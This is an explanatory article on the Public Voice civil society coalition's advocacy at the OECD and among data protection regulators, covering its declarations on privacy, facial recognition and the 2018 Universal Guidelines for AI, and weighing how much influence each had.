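# Marc Rotenberg's Public Voice coalition and civil society in AI policymaking

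## What is the Public Voice, and how did it win NGOs a place at the OECD?

The Public Voice is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that works to give civil society (non-commercial groups and independent experts) a say in international policy on the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, set it up in 1996. The coalition is known mostly for joint declarations, including the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 and the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. Its main institutional gain came in 2008, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed to recognise an advisory body for civil society, ten years after NGOs first asked for one.

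Biographies of Marc Rotenberg credit him with founding the coalition, while The Public Voice's own site credits EPIC. The difference hardly matters for 1996, because Rotenberg directed EPIC at the time. It matters more for the coalition's later work, when groups from several continents shared the drafting and organising.

EPIC was founded in 1994 to draw public attention to new privacy problems such as the Clipper Chip, a US government design for encryption that officials could unlock. The Public Voice had the wider aim of promoting public participation in decisions about the future of the internet. It held conferences alongside official meetings, published reports, and paid for NGO representatives to travel. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute provided its early funding. The coalition lists events it has held in 18 cities.

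The OECD, founded in 1961, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its staff research a subject, committees of national officials debate drafts, and member governments then adopt a recommendation by consensus. Governments are not legally bound to follow it. Campaigners still try to influence these texts because national laws often grow out of them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. EFF cites the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines, on which many countries based their privacy laws. Governments also have less reason to ignore a text that they have spent months negotiating and have agreed to.

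The Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) began representing business and organised labour in this process in 1962, soon after it started, but privacy, consumer and human rights groups had no such committee.

### Paris, 1996: encryption

"The Public Voice" began as part of the title of a one-day conference that EPIC and the French magazine Planète Internet held in Paris on 25 September 1996. It brought together cryptographers, lawyers and human rights advocates just before officials from OECD countries met there to work on guidelines for encryption policy. The US government was pushing for key escrow, a disputed scheme in which a third party holds a copy of a user's decryption key so that the authorities can obtain it. Under a White House plan of 1 October 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they built an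 escrow system. After that, they could not export systems without escrow.

EPIC (1996) reported in its newsletter that Michael Kirby, a judge of the High Court of Australia who had chaired earlier OECD expert groups on privacy and security, opened the conference. Whitfield Diffie, Ross Anderson and Phil Zimmermann, all prominent in cryptography, spoke on the panels. The chair of the OECD's expert group on cryptography gave welcoming remarks. OECD delegates from Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan moderated the sessions, so some of the people negotiating the guidelines led discussions among the guidelines' likely critics the day before their own meeting.

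That day, 13 NGOs also released a resolution, published as EPIC's *Int'l Crypto Resolution Released in Paris* (1996). They urged the OECD to base its policy on a fundamental right to private communication and to resist policies that would encourage networks built for surveillance. They also asked it to look into the spread of surveillance technology, and described key escrow as a direct threat to citizens' privacy. A week later the resolution had 15 signatories, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

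The OECD adopted its guidelines on 27 March 1997, and the NGOs got a good part of what they wanted. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) states that users should have a right to choose any cryptographic method, "subject to applicable law". National policies should respect privacy, including the secrecy of communications, and government controls should go no further than government responsibilities require. The member countries compromised on access by the authorities. National policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or decrypted text, but the OECD added that this did not imply that governments should or should not legislate for such access. It also described key management systems as a possible way to balance the interests of users and police.

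The OECD declined to make key escrow an international standard, which was a defeat for the US proposal, but it left every government free to adopt escrow at home. EPIC's news page *International Cryptography Policy* overstates the outcome by calling it a rejection of escrow.

It is hard to say how much of this was the NGOs' doing, because there are other good explanations. Japan and the Scandinavian countries strongly opposed the US proposal in the negotiations, according to Digital Watch, an internet policy observatory, and the guidelines were the compromise that followed. The American software industry also disliked escrow. The timing is another reason not to give the conference too much credit. A reading list in EPIC's *OECD Cryptography Policy Guidelines* (1997) includes an article about the OECD's failure to act on key escrow, dated July 1996, two months before the Paris conference.

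### Ottawa and Honolulu: asking for a seat

The coalition went back to the OECD repeatedly over the next decade. When ministers met in Ottawa in October 1998 to discuss electronic commerce, the Public Voice and Canadian consumer and civil liberties groups held a conference alongside the meeting. The NGOs and the trade unions asked ministers to create a civil society advisory council modeled on BIAC and TUAC, with room for groups working on human rights, privacy, consumer protection and access to information.

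In *OECD Technology Foresight Forum* (2007), The Public Voice credits Ottawa with "an enhanced role" for NGOs and academic experts, but that role had no formal basis and depended on the OECD's continued goodwill. More side events followed in Paris in 1999, hosted by TUAC, and in Dubai in 2001.

By the Honolulu meeting in January 2003, the coalition had considerable goodwill at the OECD. The OECD's committee for information, computer and communications policy (ICCP) organised the Public Voice forum there jointly with the coalition. Rotenberg then reported on the forum to the delegates and passed on requests from civil society. Consumers International wanted the OECD to extend its consumer guidelines to websites that give financial or medical advice. Joichi Ito, an expert on Japanese internet policy, wanted governments to apply the OECD's privacy guidelines to their own databases. Barbara Simons,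 a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, asked for more technical experts in policymaking and warned that attackers could easily subvert a national election held over the internet.

In *The Public Voice Priorities*, Rotenberg (2003) also argued for including NGOs in the OECD's work. He told the delegates that this work had already benefited from NGO expertise, "from the development of a forward-looking cryptography policy" to the organisation's framework on security. He said participation also gave the OECD public legitimacy and helped NGOs understand the problems that governments and companies faced. He was trying to persuade the delegates as well as inform them, and he pointed to no passage in either OECD text that came from an NGO. The claim about cryptography also has the difficulties already described. The legitimacy argument is stronger because it holds even where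 NGO advice changes nothing in a text, although a sceptic could say that the OECD would welcome NGOs because they gave it legitimacy without changing its texts.

### Seoul, 2008: the declaration and the committee

The breakthrough came at the OECD's ministerial conference on the future of the internet economy, in Seoul on 17 and 18 June 2008. The day before it opened, the Public Voice, TUAC and a group of NGOs that had been preparing for the event held their own forum. The Public Voice counted more than 150 participants from 15 countries. A US ambassador and the Australian chair of the OECD's working party on security and privacy sat on separate panels.

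The forum produced the Civil Society-TUAC Seoul Declaration. Its signatories asked OECD countries to oppose mandatory internet filtering, enforce data protection laws in every sector, and establish legally enforceable international standards for data protection. They also wanted governments to protect net neutrality by stopping network operators from discriminating against particular content or applications. They opposed longer copyright terms and any scheme that would cut people off from the internet for alleged infringement. The declaration also covered labour standards, rural access, open standards and media concentration. It closed by proposing that governments judge the internet economy by people's well-being and not only by how far the technology had spread.

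The drafting was open but hurried, and some of it took place on a publicly accessible mailing list. Banks (2008), in *By end June 17th*, an email to another civil society list, asked organisations to sign by the end of that same day and apologised that the text had been final only since the day before. By 23 June, 87 organisations and 99 individuals had signed, according to The Public Voice's *OECD 2008 Ministerial Meeting on the Future of the Internet Economy* (2008), though a count the following January had 86 organisations. That is respectable support for a text with a one-day deadline, but many signatories had little time to discuss it.

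Near its end, the declaration repeated the request made in Ottawa and called on the OECD to establish a civil society advisory committee "now". This time the request succeeded. In his closing remarks, OECD Secretary-General Angel Gurría called for a process to formalise the participation of civil society and the internet's technical community. The Public Voice submitted a proposal in November, and the ICCP accepted it in December 2008, creating the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC).

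The evidence linking the coalition's demand to the official decision is much stronger here than it was for encryption. The NGOs asked for a committee, the head of the OECD backed the idea within days, and the OECD then approved a body that the NGOs had designed. But some of the credit belongs elsewhere. An OECD notice, *ICCP Committee expands participation of non-governmental stakeholders in its work*, placed the decision in a broader movement towards "multi-stakeholder" policymaking, in which governments consult business, technical experts and NGOs together. The UN's World Summit on the Information Society had endorsed this approach. The technical community also received its own Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) at the same time, without having spent ten years holding side conferences as the NGOs had.

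*Civil Society Information Advisory Council's Recommendations for Participation in Internet Regulation* (Halleck, 2008) reproduces the November proposal, which set out how CSISAC would work. To join, a person or organisation must endorse the Seoul Declaration, show a commitment to the public interest, and represent no business, technical body, government or other public policymaking institution. A steering committee of six to eight members, serving two-year terms, speaks for the membership. A liaison handles day-to-day contact with the OECD, and the Public Voice offered to supply the first one. The endorsement rule gives CSISAC a common platform, but it also means that CSISAC represents the part of civil society that already agrees with the declaration. An NGO that favours stricter copyright enforcement, for example, would have trouble joining.

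CSISAC steering committee members may see the draft documents that go to the OECD committee if they follow the organisation's disclosure rules. CSISAC can comment on those drafts, join the working parties and propose expert speakers, but it has no vote because member governments adopt the final texts. The coalition expected CSISAC to have the same standing as BIAC and TUAC within the ICCP, and hoped it would eventually become a council covering all of the OECD's work. That has not happened. On its website, CSISAC still describes its role as confined to the committee on digital policy, while the business and union committees work across the organisation.

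### The 2011 refusal

In June 2011 the OECD held a high-level meeting in Paris to agree on principles for internet policymaking. The United States had asked for the meeting, which was meant to produce a communiqué that governments, business, technical experts and civil society would all endorse. CSISAC negotiated over the draft for two weeks and then announced that it could not sign.

CSISAC's objections centred on internet intermediaries, the access providers and platforms that carry other people's content. In its statement of 28 June, CSISAC (2011) argued that the draft would push these companies to police their users on behalf of copyright holders. It said they were neither competent to decide what was legal nor the right people to do so, and that courts should decide instead. The group worried that references to "lawful" content could be read as quiet approval for network-level filtering.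 It also warned that encouraging companies to take "voluntary" steps against infringement might lead to "three strikes" schemes, under which users lose their connection after repeated accusations. CSISAC also complained about last-minute changes and how little time it had to review them.

Governments, business and the technical community agreed that same day to reopen the text. When the OECD published the final version on 29 June, CSISAC (2011) thanked the other parties for trying but again declined to endorse it. It noted that the communiqué mentioned "intellectual property" seven times but never "fair use" or "public domain".

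The disputed passage in the OECD's *Communiqué on Principles for Internet Policy-Making* (2011) comes under a heading about limiting the liability of intermediaries. It says governments "may choose" to bring the interested parties together to work out when intermediaries could help rights holders enforce their rights or reduce illegal content. Any such steps should keep burdens low, respect fair process and be compatible with fundamental rights. Taken alone, that is fairly mild. In a post for the Internet Governance Project, an academic group, an adviser to the civil society delegates gave a better reason for refusing to endorse the communiqué. He argued that its good parts mostly described how the internet already worked, whereas its bad parts described changes. Endorsing the whole package would therefore have supported change only towards more control. This argument does not depend on any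 single clause being outrageous, though a reader who thinks the safeguards would have held can reasonably disagree.

The US government welcomed the agreement. In NTIA's *Statement on the OECD's Announcement of Principles for Internet Policy-Making* (2011), the head of that agency, which handles US telecommunications policy, called it "a major achievement" that would support an open internet and the trust of its users. Karen Kornbluh, the US ambassador to the OECD, described it as part of her country's open internet agenda. Press coverage was more critical. *OECD Holds Ground On Strong IP Internet Policy Principles* (Ermert, 2011) reported that the text favoured intellectual property enforcement and that its backers had fended off attempts by public interest groups to soften it.

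BIAC and ITAC accepted the communiqué, and its opening names them among those who agreed but omits CSISAC. A few paragraphs later, it still describes "governments, private sector stakeholders and civil society" as agreeing to the principles, although CSISAC, the one body the OECD had recognised to speak for civil society on these questions, had not agreed.

In December 2011 the OECD turned the principles into a formal recommendation made up of 14 short headings, such as "Limit Internet intermediary liability", without the disputed explanations underneath. It attached the full communiqué "for information purposes". The OECD's account of who had agreed in June now mentioned governments, BIAC and ITAC, but no longer included civil society. CSISAC (2011) welcomed the result, and EFF praised the OECD for keeping the troublesome elements out of the final legal text.

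That praise was a little generous. The recommendation asks governments to take account of the 14 principles "as explained in the Communiqué", so the disputed explanations remain the official guide to what the headings mean. Two American groups, Consumers Union and the Consumer Federation of America, read the December decision in nearly the opposite way from EFF. In *Consumer Groups Applaud Decision by OECD on Internet Principles* (2011), they welcomed it because it gave the communiqué official status. It is also unclear whether CSISAC's refusal produced the shorter form. Kornbluh had announced in June that a formal recommendation would come next, and OECD recommendations with long annexes are not unusual, as the 1997 cryptography guidelines show.

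The seat let CSISAC take part in the drafting for two weeks and gave it enough influence to get a nearly finished text reopened. Journalists and other NGOs noticed its refusal, but its influence fell well short of a veto, and it could not stop the communiqué. This was still progress from 1998, when the same groups would have been holding a press conference nearby.

### CSISAC since then

CSISAC kept working with the OECD after the quarrel, and Rotenberg became more involved. CSISAC held a forum alongside the 2016 ministerial meeting in Cancún. In April 2017 the OECD invited him to represent CSISAC on the steering group of a project that linked the digital work of 14 OECD committees, and that June EPIC (2017) announced his election to a two-year term on the CSISAC steering committee. He and CSISAC's secretary, Suso Baleato, later sat in the OECD expert group that did preparatory work for the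 OECD AI Principles of 2019. In April 2020, as governments turned to digital tracking against COVID-19, the Public Voice sent the Secretary-General a statement on privacy and fundamental rights. According to CSISAC's news page for that year, *2020* (2020), the group asked the OECD to take up those concerns.

There is little public record of CSISAC's work after that. In April 2024 its website still listed the 2022–2023 steering committee, and in August 2026 its events page had no entry later than Cancún. The group may still be active, since commenting on confidential drafts leaves little public trace and NGOs with small budgets often neglect their websites. The OECD committee it was created to advise, now called the Digital Policy Committee, was still approving papers in November 2025 (OECD, 2025). It is unclear whether CSISAC commented on any of them, or on anything in 2026.

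## How did the coalition use declarations to press data protection regulators?

The coalition has relied mainly on declarations to press data protection regulators, whereas at the OECD it eventually won a committee of its own. The declarations are joint civil society texts that are open for signature and have no legal force. The regulators meet yearly as the Global Privacy Assembly, formerly the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners. The assembly has more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). Its members adopt nonbinding resolutions in a closed session.

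Commissioners can investigate companies and public bodies, but they cannot pass laws. This is probably why the coalition released its declarations at the commissioners' meeting but addressed most of the demands to "countries". A commissioner who agrees with a demand can raise it with their own government, which might not listen to an NGO.

The coalition holds its own conference alongside the official one and invites commissioners to speak. The organisers draft a short declaration, circulate it for signature and have it translated. They release it at the conference, where officials can respond, and keep collecting signatures for months. Later they cite it in campaigns and submissions to show that a demand has wide support and a long history. The Civil Society Seoul Declaration of 2008 was produced in much the same way, but the clearest example is from Madrid in 2009.

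### The Madrid Privacy Declaration

The Spanish Data Protection Agency hosted the commissioners in November 2009. It also sponsored the coalition's conference on 3 November, according to *Civil society coalition discuss global privacy standards* (2009) by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups that was a member of the coalition. A regulator was therefore supporting an event at which NGOs would lobby regulators, but the NGOs' text suggests that this did not make them timid.

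Twelve days before the conference, Rodriguez (2009) of EPIC used *Call for Signatures* to ask other groups to sign the declaration by email. She said the conference's organising committee had prepared it, and that signatures would help to "send a unified message" to the authorities. She linked to versions in several languages and promised more than two dozen. The coalition's site lists 11 translations, including Arabic, Urdu and Finnish.

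A small group had therefore written the text, and everyone else could only sign it or decline. The best defense of this process is that signing was voluntary and groups had until 28 January 2010 to decide, far longer than the single day some had in Seoul. But a group that liked nine of the demands and disliked the tenth had no obvious way to say so.

According to EDRi's *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards*, almost two hundred experts, advocates and officials attended the event. Stavros Lambrinidis, a vice-president of the European Parliament, and Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave the keynote speeches. The sessions covered cloud computing, data transfers between countries and privacy campaigns, including one against police cameras in a Madrid neighbourhood. The event ended with the declaration. EDRi reported that Canada's privacy commissioner, the vice-chair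 of the EU regulators' working group and an official of the Spanish agency were "openly supporting" it. EDRi, which had itself signed the declaration, did not record whether the three officials supported every demand.

The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* begins with duties that governments already had under human rights treaties, national constitutions, two EU directives and the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines. It refers to "obligations" to uphold the OECD principles, which overstates the force of a non-binding text. It then lists newer dangers: secret surveillance, behavioural targeting, databases of DNA and other biometric data, and internet companies that gather vast amounts of personal information without independent oversight. It identifies children, migrants and minorities as particularly at risk.

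Ten demands follow. The first three reaffirm support for fair information practices (duties for those who collect personal data and rights for the people it describes), independent regulators, and technology that minimises the collection of data. The next four urge countries to:

- ratify Convention 108, the Council of Europe's binding treaty on data protection
- adopt a comprehensive privacy framework and set up an independent authority, if they have neither
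- enforce the laws they already have
- make sure people learn promptly when someone has misused or improperly disclosed their data

The eighth demand is for research into whether "de-identifying" data really protects anonymity, and the tenth is for a new international privacy framework, with full participation by civil society.

A data protection commissioner would have little trouble agreeing to any of these, and some would strengthen the commissioners' own position. The ninth demand was much harder to accept. It called for a moratorium on developing or introducing "new systems of mass surveillance", such as facial recognition, body scanners, biometric identifiers and radio tags built into objects, until independent authorities had evaluated the systems and the public had debated them. Systems already in use could have stayed. An attendee writing in DETECTER's *Conference News* (2009), the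 blog of a European research project, thought the moratorium was perhaps the most controversial part of the declaration.

### Who was "civil society"?

By the time of the conference, more than 100 organisations and experts had signed the declaration. A week later, the list had about 95 organisations and more than 100 individuals, according to a copy published by the Citizen Lab (2009), a University of Toronto research group that had also signed. The organisations included consumer federations in Germany and the United States, a French teachers' union, a Kenyan association of technology consumers and WikiLeaks.

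Some of the signatories are connected to each other. EPIC signed, and so did Rotenberg, as a law professor. EDRi signed, along with its president and at least one of its member groups. Five chapters of the Internet Society signed separately. These overlaps are not improper, but they mean the total slightly overstates how many independent judgements are behind the text.

A more basic objection is that nobody elected these groups. The usual reply is fair: they were making a request and had no power to decide. Their moratorium would also have left the final decision to democratic debate. The reply is a weaker defense of the declaration's wording, which presents the demands as coming from "Civil Society", as though the signatories could speak for all of it. When the coalition returned to facial recognition ten years later, it began with the more modest "We the undersigned".

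Some critics worry more about American dominance than about elections. Bennett and Ruiz Diaz, in *Asia-Pacific privacy advocates discuss how to gain more influence*, describe the privacy advocacy network of about 2008 as uncoordinated, short of resources and "heavily dominated by US-based organizations". The Madrid signatures were more widely spread, and only nine of the organisations listed gave the United States as a base. But EPIC ran the appeal for signatures, and a group in Nairobi or Lima can sign a text more easily than it can help write one in the organising committee.

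### What the commissioners adopted that week

On 5 November, two days after the coalition's event, the commissioners adopted their own text, *The Madrid Resolution* (International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, 2009), which proposed international standards for handling personal data. Much of it matches the declaration. Under the resolution, organisations should collect no more data than they need and be open about how they use it. People should be able to see and correct their data and object to its use, and they should be told about serious security breaches. Every country should have an impartial and independent supervisory authority.

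The commissioners did not call for a moratorium. They came closest by saying that states should encourage measures such as privacy impact assessments before new systems go into use, but an assessment does not by itself stop a system from being used. They also let states restrict several of the principles, including those on purpose, proportionality and openness, for reasons such as national security and public safety. Restrictions had to be set out in law, include safeguards and be necessary in a democratic society, but the exception still covered many of the government surveillance programmes that most worried the NGOs.

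The commissioners had ordered work on the standards in October 2008, a year before the declaration appeared, and both texts drew on privacy principles that were already decades old, so their similarities do not show that the declaration influenced the standards. If civil society did influence the standards, it more likely did so during the drafting. EDRi's *Towards International Data Protection Standards* (2009) describes a January 2009 working meeting in Barcelona that EDRi attended with regulators, academics and businesses. *Observations on Standards Document Adopted by 31st International Conference of Data Protection*, a commentary by the law firm Hunton, reports that advocates and companies attended two such meetings, but only data protection authorities could join the final drafting session.

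In April 2010, European data protection authorities resolved to seek binding worldwide standards and to encourage more countries to join Convention 108, in a text published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2010). Both aims are close to demands in the declaration, but it is again hard to tell whether the declaration influenced them. The authorities said they were building on the standards from the official Madrid conference, and they had their own reasons to want stronger law.

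Independent scholarship does not settle whether the declarations influenced regulators. The main book on these groups, Colin Bennett's *The Privacy Advocates*, came out in 2008, before the Madrid Declaration. Bennett and Ruiz Diaz credit the network with "some notable successes" in working alongside regulators. But Parsons (2008), in a review of Bennett's book, wrote that advocates had arguably done very little to raise privacy standards internationally. He also wished that Bennett had shown more clearly where particular campaigns had affected the policy process. That evidence is missing for the coalition's declarations too. Neither was a complete outsider, since Parsons was Bennett's doctoral student and Bennett signed the Madrid Declaration.

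The declaration proved useful in later campaigns. In February 2012 EPIC (2012) asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to recommend suspending the use of facial recognition until there were adequate safeguards. That October the FTC recommended "best practices" for companies instead, though it advised against using the technology at all in some sensitive places. In its report on the decision, *Federal Trade Commission Proposes "Best Practices" for Facial Recognition Technology* (2012), EPIC pointed out that the Madrid signatories had made a similar recommendation to its own, which made EPIC look less isolated.

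### Tirana, 2019: a moratorium on facial recognition

The coalition took up facial recognition again in October 2019, when Rotenberg presented the new declaration at the commissioners' meeting in Tirana, Albania. More than 60 organisations, and experts in 30 countries, had endorsed it by 23 October, according to EPIC's *Civil Society Urges Global Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019). The signatories included Privacy International, Access Now and the Algorithmic Justice League.

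The Public Voice's *Declaration* (2019) is narrower than the Madrid text. The signatories accepted that some uses of facial recognition benefit the user, such as confirming a person's identity. They objected to its use for mass surveillance, because cameras can identify very large numbers of people across a city, often without their knowledge. They urged countries to suspend further deployment for that purpose, check whether existing systems had obtained their data lawfully, and destroy any data obtained unlawfully. They also called for research into bias and other risks, and for legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines "before further deployment". They cited the Madrid Declaration as a precedent.

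The coalition was slightly unclear about how much it wanted to stop. In the first line, it called for a moratorium on the "use" of facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which would mean switching systems off. But its specific demand was only to suspend "further deployment", which would leave existing cameras running unless a review found a problem with their data.

Signing this declaration took little effort, and some signatories expected little from it. Schneier (2019), a well-known security expert, had signed it and urged readers to do the same in *Public Voice Launches Petition for an International Moratorium on Using Facial Recognition*. He did not think countries would "magically adopt" the moratorium, but he thought it important to "register our dissent". This is a sensible defence of signing, though it claims much less than that declarations change policy. Support kept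 growing, and a year later more than 100 organisations and 1,200 experts had backed the declaration.

### Conditions, not a halt

The regulators replied in stages. In its *Adopted Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology*, the Global Privacy Assembly (2020) warned of widespread surveillance, biased results and harm to human rights, but also said the technology could benefit security and public safety. Its members called for necessity, proportionality, transparency and suitable laws, but not for any suspension, and promised to agree on detailed principles the following year.

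One passage is close to the coalition's Tirana declaration from a year earlier. The regulators wrote that risks needed to be identified and reduced, through legal frameworks and safeguards, "before facial recognition technology is deployed". But requiring safeguards first is a standard idea in data protection, and the regulators did not mention the declaration. They noted only that public bodies, private organisations and civil society had all expressed concern.

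Rotenberg had by then founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. In its report on the 2020 meeting, CAIDP noted that the regulators had "stopped short of endorsing a formal ban", although the Tirana declaration had called only for a suspension, a weaker measure. CAIDP also noted how few NGOs had taken part. The assembly met online that year, which made a side conference less useful, and the European consumer organisation BEUC was the only civil society group with observer status.

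The detailed principles arrived in October 2022, a year late, in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022). The regulators said that an organisation using facial recognition should have a clear lawful basis and show that nothing less intrusive would do the job, not just that the technology is convenient. If it wants to identify people, rather than confirm that they are who they say they are, it should also show a clear public interest, and commercial gain will generally not count as one. Police should treat a match as a possible lead, not as conclusive evidence.

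These principles are about how organisations should behave. The regulators acknowledged that governments had an important role in setting the legal framework, but left that role outside the document's scope. Since a moratorium would have to come from governments, this more or less ruled one out.

Many of the same regulators had gone further elsewhere. The 2022 text includes a warning that every data protection authority in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had proposed banning the recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. For those spaces, the proposed ban was stronger than what the coalition had requested in Tirana. The assembly needed a text that members from very different legal systems could accept, which may explain why it settled for conditions.

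The coalition called for a halt long before these regulators did, but it is hard to show that it persuaded them. Sweden's authority had prohibited facial recognition in schools before the Tirana declaration, whose signatories cited that decision. Other NGOs were also running large campaigns, and more than 200 organisations and experts joined the open letter in Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe calls for strict regulation of facial recognition* reports that a Council of Europe committee recommended a democratic debate on a possible moratorium in uncontrolled environments, which was the closest match to the coalition's wording. The committee may have been influenced by the Madrid Declaration or the wider campaign, or it may have had the same concerns independently.

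### From moratorium to ban

CAIDP has continued the campaign but calls for a ban instead of a moratorium. In March 2021 it backed a European citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance. In October 2022, the month the regulators adopted their principles, CAIDP posted its own call for a ban on facial surveillance and other forms of mass biometric identification. It based the campaign on its report *AI and Democratic Values*, which found that facial surveillance was the most controversial use of AI and the one most closely associated with the denial of fundamental rights. EPIC now also supports a ban on face surveillance, although The Public Voice still features the moratorium on its home page.

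The change from a conditional halt to a ban makes sense. The Tirana signatories wanted a halt until countries had rules, standards and guidelines, so a government can adopt weak ones and claim to have met the demand. A ban would not allow this, but it is harder to win, especially from regulators who have already explained in two resolutions how organisations may use the technology.

The argument has since moved largely to legislatures. In the United States, Senator Markey introduced a bill on 30 September 2026 to stop the government from using face surveillance and other biometric surveillance, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*.

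## What do the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI say, and what influence have they had?

The Universal Guidelines for AI are twelve principles that the Public Voice coalition released in Brussels on 23 October 2018. As in Madrid, the coalition held its own event alongside the commissioners' conference. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reports that Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the Guidelines there. The commissioners adopted their own declaration on AI ethics the same day. It covered fairness, transparency and bias but, unlike the Guidelines, did not prohibit any practice outright or require that any system be shut down.

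More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the Guidelines by the launch. EPIC counted more than 230 experts and 60 organisations by December. A notice held by OSA Archivum, an archive in Budapest, lists more than 250 experts and 60 organisations about six months after the launch, so support levelled off fairly quickly. The Tirana declaration later drew far more experts, but some of the Guidelines' signatories were influential, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion.

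EPIC's claim that the Guidelines were "the first human rights framework for AI" is doubtful. Five months earlier, human rights groups had issued the Toronto Declaration to apply human rights law to machine learning, and the coalition's own list of references includes it. The Guidelines do cover more subjects than the Toronto Declaration, which deals mainly with equality and discrimination.

### The twelve principles

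The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) begins with people's right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including "the factors, the logic, and techniques" that produced it. The second right is to "a final determination made by a person".

The next seven principles are obligations on institutions, meaning the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI. They must:

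- tell the public which institution is responsible for an AI system
- ensure that the system does not reflect unfair bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions
- evaluate its purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and take responsibility for its decisions
- ensure that those decisions are accurate, reliable and valid
- establish where the data came from, and assure its quality and relevance
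- assess the public safety risks of systems that control physical devices, and put safety controls in place
- secure the system against cyberattacks

The guidelines also prohibit institutions from running secret profiling systems and national governments from keeping "a general-purpose score" on their citizens or residents. Finally, an institution must terminate an AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible".

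Some of these principles are hard to apply as written. The right to a human decision, for example, seems to rule out self-driving cars, because nobody can approve each steering decision. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) accepts that a prior human decision would be impossible or impractical in such cases, and says the principle instead requires a person to assess the outcome when the system fails.

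The exception for cases where a prior human decision is impractical is sensible for cars, but other institutions could claim it too. A lender with a million applications might also call prior human decisions impractical. No one would then look at an applicant's case until the applicant showed that the system had failed, and the drafters did not explain who decides what counts as failure.

The Universal Guidelines for AI concede that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but they still require the institution to ensure that an explanation is possible. On fairness, they state that all automated systems reflect some bias and that there is "no simple answer" to which biases are unfair. They are stricter about assessment. If an assessment reveals substantial risks, the project "should not move forward", and the Guidelines do not add that large benefits might justify going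 ahead.

The memorandum also explains why only governments are barred from "unitary scoring", the practice of giving each person a single number for many purposes. The drafters worried that such a number would determine a person's prospects in many areas of life at once. They expected companies to try it too, but thought competition and regulation might restrain them, whereas nothing would counterbalance a government's score.

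This argument is weak. Lenders and landlords choose the scoring company, not the people being scored, so competition could easily produce more intrusive scores. Governments sometimes face courts and elections. A better reason to single out governments is that they can attach legal penalties to a score, and most people cannot move to another country to escape it.

### Changes to the draft

The coalition invited comments on a 9 October draft of the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the two weeks before the launch, it loosened some principles and tightened others.

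The draft prohibited systems that reflect "bias", but the final text prohibits only "unfair bias". The drafters believed that every system has some bias, so this change makes the duty possible to meet, but it also lets institutions argue that their bias is fair. The coalition also dropped a requirement that decisions be replicable, so someone who challenges a decision cannot insist that the institution run the system again and get the same result.

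It also dropped a sentence that limited secondary uses of data "collected for AI processing" to the original purpose of collection. Such limits are a basic part of privacy law, so it is striking that a privacy coalition left them out. The omission matters less than it might, because the sentence did not clearly cover data that companies had gathered for some other purpose and later used to train an AI system, a practice that people now often complain about.

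The ban on scoring also became narrower. The draft barred national governments from keeping any "score on its citizens or residents", which, read literally, would have stopped a tax office from rating returns for fraud risk. The final version bans only general-purpose scores, so it allows such ratings.

But the coalition also added a duty to evaluate a system before deployment, and required institutions to implement safety controls as well as assess risks. It extended the "primary responsibility" for AI to institutions that fund it. EPIC used this last change three days after the launch, when it told the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of research, that the Guidelines applied to bodies like it and urged it to adopt them (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2018).

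The change to the termination duty matters most. In the draft, an institution had to terminate a system "if it will lose control" of it, so the duty applied before the loss. In the final text, the duty applies once human control "is no longer possible". By then the institution may be unable to comply, because switching a system off is itself a form of control. The duty still makes sense where operators can no longer direct a system but can cut its power. The new wording also leaves out a case the draft seemed to cover, where criminals steal a system and its owner loses control of it, but human control is still possible.

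### Rotenberg and the OECD principles

Rotenberg helped draft the Guidelines with Lorraine Kisselburgh, then a scholar in residence at EPIC, and others. Around the same time, he was working on the OECD AI Principles as an expert. In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023), he praised the OECD for winning the support of 50 countries, but said it had been "a bit reluctant to tackle some of the hard AI problems", particularly the need to prohibit certain AI technologies. He described the Guidelines as a way to address issues that the OECD principles "simply did not reach".

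He is right about the content. The OECD's five principles for AI systems cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability, and none of them bans anything. But the OECD adopted them in May 2019, seven months after the Brussels launch, so the Guidelines' drafters could not have been filling gaps in a finished text.

The Guidelines may have been intended to shape OECD policy. Six days before the launch, CSISAC, the civil society council at the OECD, announced that it planned to propose them as a reference for the OECD's own policy. Its announcement, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also invited members to sign and named the Madrid Privacy Declaration as the drafters' main reference document.

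The 2019 OECD principles state that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it, nearly the same phrase as in the Guidelines' right to transparency. It is quite plausible that the OECD borrowed the wording, since a drafter of the Guidelines was also among its experts. But EU data protection law already gave people a right to information about "the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and the coalition's memorandum cites that law, so both texts may have drawn on it.

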